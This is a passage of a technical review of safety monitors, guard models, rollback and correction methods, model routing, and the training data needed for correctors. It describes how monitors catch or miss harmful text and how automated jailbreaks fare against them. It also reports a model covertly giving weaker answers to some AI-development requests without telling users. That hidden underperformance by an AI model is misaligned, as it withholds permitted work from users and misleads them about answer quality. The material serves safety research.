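| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

False alarms caused most of the drop. On answers still being generated, the largest judge still caught 98% of the harmful ones but also flagged 37% of the harmless ones, up from 7% on complete answers. This judge was worse than the smaller ones even on complete answers, which suggests that its training went poorly and that the 19-point gap at this size overstates the monitor's advantage.

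In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found that a similar judge mostly missed harmful answers instead. On complete answers, it was almost as accurate as Qwen3Guard, a guard model built for streaming. On answers still being generated, it caught only 57.5% of the harmful ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 94.8%. It also flagged more of the harmless ones than Qwen3Guard did. Guan and colleagues had set the thresholds to limit false alarms, which is probably why the judge's weakness showed up mainly as missed harmful answers.

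### How the streaming monitor learns

The monitor gives each new token a harm score, $c_i$, based on the question and the answer so far. To label its training data, Li and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences in each answer. They then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. The method is crude, since a harmful sentence can contain many harmless nouns.

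During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer and produces a score, $c_{\text{whole}}$. One part of the loss connects the two scorers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{whole}} + c_{\text{whole}}\max_i c_i\big).$$

This term is large when the whole answer looks harmful but no single token does. If $c_{\text{whole}}$ is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. Raising that token score to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.09. The token scorer thus learns to predict a whole-answer score that depends on text still to come. Without this term, the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor's F1 score fell from 97.9 to 92.5.

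In use, the software removes the whole-answer scorer and stops the main model once $k$ tokens have passed the threshold. In tests, raising $k$ increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. A children's service might therefore choose a smaller $k$ than a shop's help desk.

The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within their first 10%, and the average stop came after 18%. It may be this fast partly because it also reads the question. In Li and colleagues' data, nearly 99% of harmful answers followed a harmful request, so a rule that judged only the request would have been right about 79% of the time. Readers can still see harmful text before the monitor stops an answer, because the harmful words were spread fairly evenly through these answers.

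### CARE: hold back the newest words, then retry

A short delay can keep harmful words off the screen. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, keep the newest 40 tokens in a buffer and show the reader only the text before it. The process works like this:

1. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the question and the whole answer so far, including the buffer.
2. If it flags the text, the software deletes the buffer and returns the main model to its state before those 40 tokens.
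3. A separate prompt gives the main model the question and its flagged answer, and asks for a brief self-criticism that opens with an apology.
4. The self-criticism fills the buffer, and the main model continues from there. The software allows up to five attempts.

The self-criticism becomes part of the answer, so the reader sees a reply that turns into an apology. No model in CARE is specially trained to repair text; the guard model triggers the correction, and the main model corrects itself.

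Hu and colleagues tested CARE with Qwen2.5 7B on BeaverTails. The main model alone gave harmful answers 12.3% of the time. The table compares three ways of refilling the buffer. Quality is the share of answers that GPT-4o judged better than its own.

| After the rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model simply tries again | 10.1% | 58.3% | 66 tokens |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.6% | 49.6% | 58 tokens |
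| Self-criticism | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57 tokens |

Retrying without any change helped little, probably because the main model continued from the same prefix. Contrastive decoding lowers the scores of words favoured by an "uncensored" model instructed to be unsafe. When Hu and colleagues applied it at full strength to every token of every answer, quality fell almost to zero and 6.6% of answers were still harmful. Answers were both safer and better when they applied it only to flagged passages.

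Every reader waits for 40 tokens at the start and 40 more for each rollback. At 50 tokens per second, CARE's average wait of 57 tokens would take 1.1 seconds, plus the guard model's running time.

Hu and colleagues also tested a version that uses less compute. It rolls back only once, after which contrastive decoding stays on for the rest of the answer and the guard model stops checking. The average wait fell to 40 tokens. At full strength, harmful answers fell to 3.5%, but so did quality, to 45.4%.

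### How far to roll back

Deleting more text worked better than retrying more often. With a 20-token buffer, extra retries stopped reducing the share of harmful answers at about 4.5%. With one retry and larger buffers, the share fell to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. The largest buffer in this test held 60 tokens, so a wait of 120 implies about one rollback per answer. The system was probably interrupting many harmless answers too, which would fit the gradual loss of quality that Hu and colleagues report.

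*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) rolls back one claim at a time. It presents a theorem that the final answers follow the main model's distribution, restricted to answers the guard model accepts. The theorem seems too strong for a system that reconsiders only the latest claim.

Suppose the main model opens with claim A or claim B equally often. After A, the next claim is unsafe 90% of the time, and after B it is never unsafe. If the system discarded each unsafe answer and started again, one in eleven final answers would open with A. If it rolled back only the second claim, half would open with A, because the system never revisits the opening. All the final answers would pass the guard model either way, but rolling back would leave far more that open with the riskier claim.

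Kang and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the system's average risk from a set of calibration prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a measured risk of 2%, their formula gives a limit of about 3.1% at 95% confidence. The limit applies only to prompts similar to the calibration set, and attackers have strong reason to use different ones. The calculation also relies on the guard model's scores to measure risk, so it leaves out any harm the guard model misses.

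### Backtracking trained with a critic's feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) train the main model to cancel its own harmful text. The model writes a special token for the type of violation, then another for the number of tokens to delete. The software removes those tokens from the reader's screen, and the model continues writing.

The main model continues with the deleted violation still in its context, next to the signal that cancelled it, whereas in CARE the model returns to an earlier state. A small buffer can keep the reader from seeing the violation.

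Training begins with examples of backtracking and continues with reinforcement learning. A critic, which is a language model prompted to find violations, judges each answer and determines the reward:

| What the main model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote harmful text and left it | −1 |
| Deleted harmful text and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text and continued badly | −0.2 |
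| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |

These numbers determine how readily the model should delete text. Let $p$ be the probability that the latest text is harmful, and suppose every correction succeeds. Leaving the text earns $1-2p$ on average, and deleting it earns $p - 0.5(1-p)$, so deleting is better when $p$ exceeds about 43%. A successful correction earns as much as an answer that needed none, so the reward discourages a harmful first attempt only because the correction might fail.

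Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On harmful requests from real chat logs, the full method reduced the share of harmful answers from 24–28% to 1–2%, while training on the backtracking examples alone reduced it only to 14–17%. Against an attack that plants harmful material partway through an answer, training on the examples alone worked as well as the full method. Both reduced the attack's success rate from 68–81% to 7% or less.

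In one test, the full method gave harmful answers to 1% of requests. When Sel and colleagues prevented the trained model from writing its backtracking tokens, the rate rose to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model. Most of the benefit therefore came from deleting harmful text rather than avoiding it in the first place. Blocking the tokens only in the middle of answers raised the rate from 1% to 7%.

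Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than 0.3 points. Those tests contain few harmless requests that look dangerous, so they would not measure needless backtracking. Compared with an earlier method that repeated the harmful passage before rewriting it, the new signal saved about 73 tokens per correction, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

A critic that was 82% accurate, instead of about 98%, still reduced harmful answers to 2–4%. The critic is used only during training, and the main model runs alone afterward. The method therefore trains the main model further rather than adding an intervention model, although the reader sees the same result as with an outside system that rolls text back.

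### SafeRI: continue with different weights

Each time SafeRI's risk classifier, the recogniser, flags the text, SafeRI switches on its LoRA weights for eight tokens, without deleting anything. Ma and colleagues trained these weights on answers that change direction just before the first harmful words. In one published example, the answer to a dangerous request changes direction with the words "But it could be unsafe and illegal so I should refuse".

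SafeRI adds few parameters to the main model. For Qwen3.5 9B, the recogniser has about 8,000 and the LoRA about 6 million. Ma and colleagues compared SafeRI with the same LoRA left on for every token, and with a version of the main model they trained with DPO. The general score is the average of three image-understanding tests. XSTest measures whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous and refuses harmful ones.

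| Qwen3.5 9B | Average of five safety tests | General score | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 86.6 | 67.9 | 90.5 |
| SafeRI | 88.9 | 67.6 | 90.5 |
| Same LoRA, always on | 89.4 | 60.4 | 81.3 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 45.0 | 86.9 |

Using the gate to limit when the LoRA was applied kept most of the safety benefit of the always-on LoRA and removed nearly all of the damage. The average safety gain of 2.3 points looks small partly because the main model was already safe on most requests. On one set of harmful requests with images, unsafe answers fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. For three other main models, the average safety gain was only 0.7 to 1.2 points.

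Ma and colleagues chose the threshold and the eight-token window partly by their scores on the same benchmarks used for the results, so the results are probably a little too favourable. The window's length had an erratic effect, and extending it from 8 tokens to 12 erased the whole safety gain.

The recogniser responds to the answer as well as the request. Ma and colleagues tested it on safe and unsafe beginnings of answers to the same questions. It flagged 92% of the unsafe beginnings, and 88.5% of those it flagged were unsafe. In separate safety tests, 4% to 8% of the gate's first openings were on harmless text.

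On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per answer, compared with 7.5 for the main model alone. Based on the reported speeds, SafeRI wrote about 183 tokens per answer and the main model 246. The always-on LoRA took 5.0 seconds because it gave short refusals.

SafeRI barely helped against an automated attack in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request until it works. The attack succeeded on the first attempt 20.0% of the time without SafeRI and 19.4% with it. Within ten attempts, it succeeded 25.3% of the time without SafeRI and 24.1% with it. SafeRI seems better at catching the main model's occasional unsafe outputs than at stopping deliberate attacks.

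### Blocking, rewriting and steering harder

Guan and colleagues compared three ways to handle a flagged answer after the main model had finished. Blocking replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. Corrective rewriting generates a new answer with an instruction to act as a safety editor that removes harmful help and keeps useful content. Stronger steering generates the answer again while pushing the main model's hidden states further towards safe behaviour.

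The comparison addresses a common problem. Guan and colleagues made Qwen2.5 14B safer by DPO, then trained it further on ordinary, harmless instructions. Its rate of harmful answers under two known attacks rose from 5.8% to 50.0%. A version protected by internal steering went from 15.7% to 63.9%. The table shows how well blocking and rewriting made up for the lost protection, with a probe as the trigger:

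| Main model after further training | Response to flagged answers | Harmful answers under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| DPO | Block | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| DPO | Rewrite | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Internal steering | None | 63.9% | 11.6% |
| Internal steering | Block | 5.6% | 12.8% |

Blocking and rewriting worked equally well here, and their refusals differed by only one of 250 harmless requests. Blocking was more dependable across models of different sizes, while rewriting worked best with the larger, more capable ones. The main reason to rewrite is to give a more useful answer than a refusal, but neither measure shows whether the rewritten answers were more useful.

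Stronger steering was unreliable and, at some alarm thresholds, increased the number of harmful answers. Lowering the threshold made the system intervene more often. On requests without an attack, aggressive intervention sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, even where few harmful answers remained to prevent. The attacks in these tests were fixed in advance, so the results do not cover attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

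The choice of trigger mattered less than what the system did once triggered. When Guan and colleagues blocked a smaller model's answers, one attack's success rate fell from 18.5% to 2.2% whether the trigger was a probe or Qwen3Guard. A probe needs much less compute if it can read hidden states that the main model computes anyway. In this experiment, the probe read the hidden states of a different model, which had to reread every answer.

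### Guard models that find and rewrite risky words

An ordinary guard model gives a verdict on a text without identifying which words caused it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, from a diffusion language model, the type that can fill in words anywhere in a text. It compares how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" each explain the text $x$:

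$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

A positive score means the text looks more like unsafe writing than safe writing. The guard model estimates both terms by hiding words and predicting them, so it can also measure how much each word contributes. A word with a log-probability of −2 under the "unsafe" label and −6 under the "safe" label adds 4 to the score, making it a candidate for replacement.

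Lek and colleagues used this to rewrite users' requests, not models' answers. Without further training, LLaDA-Guard turned an average of 60.7% of unsafe requests into safe ones. That figure does not measure whether the rewritten requests still asked for anything the user wanted. A similar method might one day repair single words in an answer, but changing a few words would not make a detailed set of dangerous instructions safe.

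### Switching models in Claude

Companies already use harm-based triggers to pass conversations from one model to another. Anthropic routes many flagged requests from its most capable public models, the Fable series, to a model from its Opus series. The substitutes are general-purpose models rather than ones trained to continue another model's text.

The current rules, as of December 2026, appear in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5. Each cell shows what happens to a flagged request:

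| Subject | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both helpful and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Some work on building advanced AI models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

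Classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and saved memories, so text that the user did not write can cause a switch to the Opus model. Claude's apps show a notice about the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The Opus model has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.

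Developers who build on Anthropic's models must themselves turn on switching to a substitute model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a partly written answer is being streamed, the substitute continues from the unfinished text, and a marker shows where it took over. If the answer arrives all at once, the service drops the unfinished text and the substitute starts again without seeing it. If the developer has not set up a substitute, the request ends in a refusal, and Anthropic advises discarding any partial text.

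With streaming, the substitute model therefore does take over partway through an answer, but the aim differs from SafeRI's. Anthropic sets safeguards according to what each model can do, because a less capable model gives a malicious user less help. The substitute may answer the same question in full. It is not told during the handover to change the subject or warn the reader, although its own safeguards still apply.

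A switch partway through a response costs more because Anthropic charges for the text from both models. For about an hour after a switch, the service normally sends messages in that conversation straight to the substitute, which avoids another predictable refusal.

### False alarms and the June 2026 dispute

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's biology classifier too broad at first. Almost every biology question, including ordinary questions about health, went to a less capable model. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was delaying the model's release by weeks or months.

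In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses and retrained it on new data. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now trigger far fewer switches. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design still often triggers switches, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable models for that work. The 85% figure covers all biology-related switches, so it does not measure what share of the remaining ones are mistakes.

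When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its safety documentation disclosed that, as a further safeguard, the model would give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5 produced the weaker answers itself, without a second model.

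AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in this way, and others accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". By the next day, the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Flagged requests of this type now go openly to Opus 5.

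A hidden reduction in quality is harder to correct than a visible switch. Users who see a notice can reword the request, try another product or report a mistake, but without one they may believe the poor answer. Anthropic would also get fewer reports of false alarms to help it improve its classifier.

### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI, by contrast, switches models to respond better to people in distress. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, and OpenAI was testing the system by the end of that month.

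Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described its rules for switching models in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. It chooses the model separately for each message, and the change is temporary. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

The substitute answers the user's latest message from the beginning rather than continuing a half-written reply. The Decoder reported that users had also identified a stricter variant labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". The name suggests special safety training, which is different from training to continue another model's text.

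Many subscribers objected, especially those who had chosen GPT-4o and found another model answering. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that users could not turn the routing off and often could not tell when it happened. An unexplained change of tone mid-conversation could upset someone already in distress. A notice of the switch might also upset them, because they would learn that the system had classed their message as a risk.

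## The training data an intervention model needs

Modules that redirect unsafe text and correctors need training examples that pair a flawed or risky text with what they should write in response. General-purpose substitute models don't need such examples.

### Three formats

Suppose someone asks, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I still eat it?" The table gives an invented training example in each of the three main formats:

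| Format | What the model reads, besides the question | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer (Aligner) | Flawed answer: "Yes. Reheat it until it steams, because heat destroys anything harmful." | Corrected answer: "No, throw it away. Bacteria in rice can produce a toxin at room temperature, and reheating does not destroy it." |
| One sentence (Stream Aligner) | Prefix: "Bacteria can multiply in rice overnight." Flawed sentence: "Reheating it until it steams makes it safe." | Corrected sentence: "Reheating kills many of the bacteria but does not destroy the toxin they may have produced." |
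| Redirection (SafeRI) | Risky prefix: "Rice keeps better than most leftovers, so it is fine to" | Bridging phrase: "... no, I should stop there." Safe continuation: "Throw the rice away, because bacteria may have produced a toxin in it." |

The redirection format contains no flawed text to revise, because the developer discards everything from the first clearly risky word onwards. The sentence was already heading towards bad advice, so safe advice would make no sense after it without the bridging phrase.

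Ma and colleagues built SafeRI's examples from SPA-VL, a public set of questions about images, each with better and worse answers. A group of AI models picked out the unsafe answers and found the point where each answer turned unsafe. A stronger model then wrote the bridging phrase and the safe continuation. Ma and colleagues also used that point to train SafeRI's trigger to treat the moment just before it as risky and earlier moments as ordinary.

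Choosing that point is difficult because an answer can become unsafe gradually. If the point is too early, the trigger learns to interrupt harmless text, and if it is too late, unsafe words appear before the module acts.

### How Aligner's examples came about

Ji and colleagues started with 27,000 questions from public sources, including conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters answered them. Filtering left 57,000 question-answer pairs. After revision and further filtering, about 50,000 training examples remained.

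GPT-4 revised about 43% of the answers, paid annotators 27% and Llama 2 70B 7%. The remaining 23% or so may be the original answers that Ji and colleagues kept because they were already helpful, harmless and honest.

Each of the two AI revisers received the question, the answer, a set of rules and a critique of how the answer broke them. Its instructions were to remove the harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no outside information, and leave harmless answers alone.

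However, the instructions included a worked example that changed far more than the written rule allowed. In it, a user wants to embarrass someone in return for an insult, and the original answer suggests messing with the person's things. The edited answer recommends building self-confidence instead and keeps almost none of the original wording. A reviser that imitated the example would make similarly large changes, and Aligner would learn to make them too.

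The human annotators first wrote a harmless answer, then used it and the original to write a final version that was also helpful. Since the AI revisers had instructions not to add information, Aligner probably learned much of its tendency to add useful details from the human revisions.

An ordinary preference pair can also serve as a correction pair, with the worse answer as the input and the better one as the target. Ji and colleagues trained versions of Aligner on existing preference datasets and compared them with DPO. Aligner's net win rate over DPO for helpfulness was 49.1% with their own correction data, 27.2% with UltraFeedback, and 5.6% with HH-RLHF, an older collection of human preferences. One possible reason is that the better answer in a preference pair is usually a separate attempt, so it doesn't show how to edit the worse one. The datasets also differ in their questions and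 quality, so the comparison can't isolate this cause.

### Why training begins with copying

Aligner's training starts with examples in which the correct output is the original answer unchanged, then moves to pairs of original and corrected answers. Ji and colleagues took the idea of starting with copying from residual networks, in which each layer learns a change to its input instead of a new output. Without this first stage, a language model shown a question and an answer might ignore the answer and write its own. Once the model has learned to copy, it only has to learn where to change the original.

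Ji and colleagues tested this first stage with 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data, which is 1,000 to 25,000 examples if the full set has 50,000. They report that copying first improved the final results on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, and that the benefit peaked at "10k to 50k". The lower figure matches the 20% setting, but the upper one would be the entire dataset, twice the largest amount tested. The experiment therefore supports some initial copying but doesn't establish how much is best. They also rated the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness but did not measure the damage rate, which copying should affect most directly.

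### How many examples should need no correction

The share of copy examples also teaches a corrector how often to expect a flaw. Let $f$ be the share of training examples that contain one. Let $L$ be how likely an answer's features are in a flawed answer, divided by how likely they are in a good one. A corrector that has learned its data well will put the odds that the answer needs correcting at

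$$\text{odds} = L \times \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Suppose an answer looks twice as typical of good answers as of flawed ones, so $L = 0.5$. If 80% of the training examples contained a flaw, the corrector's odds are 2 to 1 in favour of correcting the answer. But if only 10% of the main model's answers are flawed when it is in use, the true odds that this one is flawed are 1 to 18. The corrector would then tend to rewrite an answer that has about a 95% chance of being fine.

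The share of copy examples should therefore be close to the share of good answers expected in use. This is hard to arrange for a corrector like Aligner, which serves many main models of different quality. If the share of copy examples is very large, a corrector can achieve a low training loss by copying almost everything.

### Stream Aligner's sentences

Lou and colleagues needed corrections to single sentences, which existing datasets did not provide. They took 22,495 prompts from HH-RLHF and 3,504 questions from the three easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Five models, from Alpaca 7B to Llama 3 70B, wrote the draft sentences. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 110B then revised them, following the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

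In one published example, a bad sentence gives the base-12 number 1531 as 2989 in decimal. The revised sentence writes out each term of the conversion and gives the correct value, 2485.

Neutral and good are harder to tell apart. In another example, a user asks the chatbot whether it has ever thought of running someone over with a car, as in a video game. The draft declines to encourage such things, and the revision replaces this with advice to seek professional help for violent impulses. The draft was acceptable, so the revision reflects the reviser's preference. Examples like this train the corrector to change sentences that contain no error.

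The good sentences that the revisers kept are the training examples for copying. Lou and colleagues don't describe a separate training stage for copying, so the corrector apparently learns to copy and correct at the same time.

Sentence-level data also needs realistic prefixes. When the corrector is running, the prefix consists of sentences it has already copied or rewritten. If the training prefixes came straight from the main model, the corrector would encounter unfamiliar text after its first edit. Lou and colleagues generated their data with the same draft-and-revise loop that Stream Aligner uses, so later prefixes probably included revised sentences. But the revisers were much stronger than the 2-billion-parameter corrector, so the prefixes it produces will contain more mistakes than the training prefixes did.

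### Errors in training and errors in use

A corrector can only learn to fix the kinds of errors in its training data, so those errors should resemble the ones it will have to correct. The closest match is on-policy errors, which are mistakes made by the same language model whose output it will correct. These usually fit the surrounding text, so they are harder to notice than errors inserted by hand, which may clash with it.

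Aligner's results are only weak evidence that an intervention model needs training answers like the ones it will correct. Its training answers came from small open models. When it corrected summaries of dialogues, the 7-billion-parameter version had net win rates of 50% to 99% over eight open models but only 6% to 10% over GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. The mismatch with its training answers could explain this gap, but the stronger models may have left less to improve. Aligner also improved the harmlessness of GPT-4's answers by more than average, which would be surprising if the mismatch were a general problem.

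*BackPlay* trains a small detector to mark doubtful tokens in a diffusion language model's text. The main model, whose weights stay frozen, then fills them in again. To make the training examples, *BackPlay* hides many of the tokens in a correct text and has the main model guess them. It then places some of the most confident guesses in a version of the text with fewer hidden tokens, and the detector learns to tell which visible tokens are wrong. The detector therefore sees early guesses alongside later context that can show they are wrong.

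In a control experiment, the researchers used random tokens as the errors and changed nothing else. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Writing more tokens per pass is faster but causes more mistakes.

| Tokens written per pass | No correction | Detector trained on random errors | Detector trained on the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 63.6% | 70.8% |
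| 5 | 47.7% | 49.4% | 59.5% |

Training the detector on the main model's own errors worked better at every speed than training it on random errors. It also led to more tokens being redone, which took more passes through the main model, but the extra passes do not explain the whole gain. With three tokens per pass, the detector trained on the model's own errors reached 70.8% in about 66 passes per answer. The detector trained on random errors needed about 79 passes to reach 70.7%, with two tokens per pass.

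At three tokens per pass, choosing tokens to redo at random scored 66.6%, higher than the detector trained on random errors. The comparison is not entirely fair, because random choice used 75 passes and the detector used 53. Still, the detector evidently missed many real errors after being trained on unrealistic ones.

The researchers froze the main model partly to keep its errors from changing while the detector learned them. When they trained both parts together in a smaller model, accuracy with correction was 62.6%, compared with 63.5% when the main model was frozen, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Joint training also lowered the main model's accuracy without correction from 61.3% to 60.6%, which can't happen when the main model is frozen.

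The detector only marks errors, so the finding applies most directly to triggers. It probably applies to separate correctors too, since they also must detect what needs changing. The labelling method is less widely useful because it counts any token that differs from the reference text as wrong, which in ordinary prose would include good synonyms.

### When the stored errors go out of date

Errors do change when the main model itself is learning to recover, as in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*. Their method trains reasoning models to turn back from unsafe reasoning:

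1. The model reasons about a request while a guard model labels each token safe or unsafe.
2. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores everything up to that point.
3. The model later continues from the stored beginning and earns a reward if its final answer is safe.
4. The store holds 256 beginnings. When it is full, each new one replaces the oldest, which may show a mistake that the model no longer makes.

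Half of the 3,000 training requests are harmless, and the model earns a reward on those only if it answers safely without refusing. These requests serve the same purpose as copy examples in a corrector's training data.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with RECAP, an earlier method that uses a fixed set of flawed beginnings. The table shows how often each model resisted attacks from the WildJailbreak test:

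| Model in training | No stored beginnings | Fixed beginnings | Its own recent beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

All the fixed beginnings came from the first model in the table or a variant of it. They helped that model and the second one, both of which had learned to reason from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, but they did not help Qwen3. This fits the idea that the errors in training data should resemble a model's own, although these results come from Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction of RECAP.

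The experiment does not show whether the beginnings helped because they were the model's own or because they were recent. A run with each model's own beginnings, collected once and never replaced, would distinguish the two explanations. If they helped because they were the model's own, a separate intervention model may need only one collection from a frozen main model until the developer updates that main model.

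Recovery remained harder from longer unsafe beginnings. After training, the first model in the table gave a safe answer 74.8% of the time when continuing from 50 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning, but 39.7% of the time when continuing from the full unsafe reasoning.

The guard model limits what the store can contain. Zhang and colleagues compared the guard model's verdicts with GPT-4o's on 2,935 pieces of partial reasoning. About 94% of the pieces it flagged were unsafe, but it missed roughly a third of the unsafe ones. A type of failure that the guard model always misses would never enter the store, so the main model would get no practice recovering from it.

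Self-ReSET trains the main model itself, so no second model runs after training. But a developer could collect the unsafe beginnings of a main model's outputs in the same way and use the same rewards to train a takeover model to continue from them.

### Keeping only corrections that lead somewhere

A replacement step can be correct without helping the main model finish the problem. In *InT* (Intervention Training), Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each replacement before training on it. They trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems it had failed to solve in 64 or 128 attempts.

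The model compares one of its failed solutions with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that reveals the final answer. The model then writes 32 continuations from the replacement, and the example stays in the dataset if at least one reaches the right answer. Of about 4,500 problems, 1,076 passed this test.

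On 334 of the hard problems, Yang and colleagues compared different starting points, with 32 attempts at each problem:

| What the model continued from | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Those steps and the error | 0.07% | 29 |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
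| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| Those steps and a replacement by a 30-billion-parameter model with the reference solution | 2.87% | 101 |

Deleting the wrong step without replacing it made almost no difference, because the model needed a better step to continue from. Rolling back without a correction would therefore probably achieve little on problems this hard. The reference solution also mattered a great deal, so the method is limited to problems that have one.

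The 32-attempt test is a fairly loose filter. If the model has a probability $p$ of succeeding from a given replacement, the replacement passes with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A replacement that gives the model a 1% chance of success passes the filter about 28% of the time, and one that gives it a 10% chance passes 97% of the time. The filter therefore keeps some weak replacements by luck and rejects others that are just as good. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the replacement step was sound. Even so, on a separate set of 235 problems, filtering the training data raised the trained model's accuracy from 5.1% to 7.7%.

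Yang and colleagues also tried hints, which were excerpts from the first third of the reference solution. They used 176 problems that the model had failed to solve in 16 attempts with a hint. Starting from the steps before the error, the model solved 11 of these problems with a hint, 18 with a replacement step and 25 with both. The choice of problems put hints at a disadvantage, but the combined result suggests that a hint and a replacement step help in different ways.

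InT trains the main model, but its filter would work equally well for training a separate corrector. The developer would keep a correction only if the main model succeeds when it continues from the corrected text. This would remove corrections that are accurate but too terse or unfamiliar for the main model to build on.

### Making recoveries with a trigger phrase

*Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces C2-Syn, a dataset of examples, none written by people, in which a model turns back from a harmful answer. The dataset starts with 50,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer. Software cuts each answer at punctuation marks about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through. After each cut, it adds a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide", and Llama 2 7B Chat writes the rest.

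Every request then has six answers: one that is safe throughout, four that switch from harmful to safe at different points, and one that is harmful throughout. Xu and colleagues rank the safe answer first, then the others by how early they switch. The six answers form 15 preference pairs per request, or 750,000 in all.

The software picks the phrase at random from a list so that a model trained on the data does not learn to rely on a single phrase. Human reviewers judged 98% of the recoveries successful. The phrase accounts for much of this success, since Llama 2 7B Chat was evidently better at completing a recovery than at starting one. When it had to continue a harmful opening without a phrase, it turned back within 32 tokens only about 62% of the time.

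Xu and colleagues used the pairs to train two main models by DPO. They report that both became better at turning away from a harmful answer partway through and at resisting attacks, without losing general ability. The same texts could train a module like SafeRI's, since each contains a prefix, a bridging phrase and a safe continuation. But the answers are cut at set fractions of their length instead of where the harmful text begins, which means many prefixes already contain some. All the requests are harmful too, so a developer would have to add ordinary requests.

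### Which words count towards the loss

In a correction pair, the flawed text is part of the input, so training doesn't teach the corrector to write it. When an example continues a risky opening, supervised training on the whole text would make the model more likely to write the opening as well as the recovery.

SafeRI's training avoids this by counting the loss only over $R$, the token positions in the bridging phrase and the safe continuation:

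$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The risky prefix still serves as context, but the module gets no credit for predicting it.

With C2-Syn's pairs, DPO has a similar effect. Suppose the preferred answer consists of a harmful opening $u$ and a recovery $c$, and the other answer has the same opening followed by more harmful text $v$. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, and the shared opening cancels:

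$$\log p(u,c \mid q) - \log p(u,v \mid q) = \log p(c \mid q,u) - \log p(v \mid q,u).$$

The same happens in the original model's log-probabilities, which DPO uses as a baseline. These pairs therefore teach the model what to do after a harmful opening without rewarding the opening. In pairs that include the safe answer, the openings differ, so training also teaches the model not to begin harmfully.

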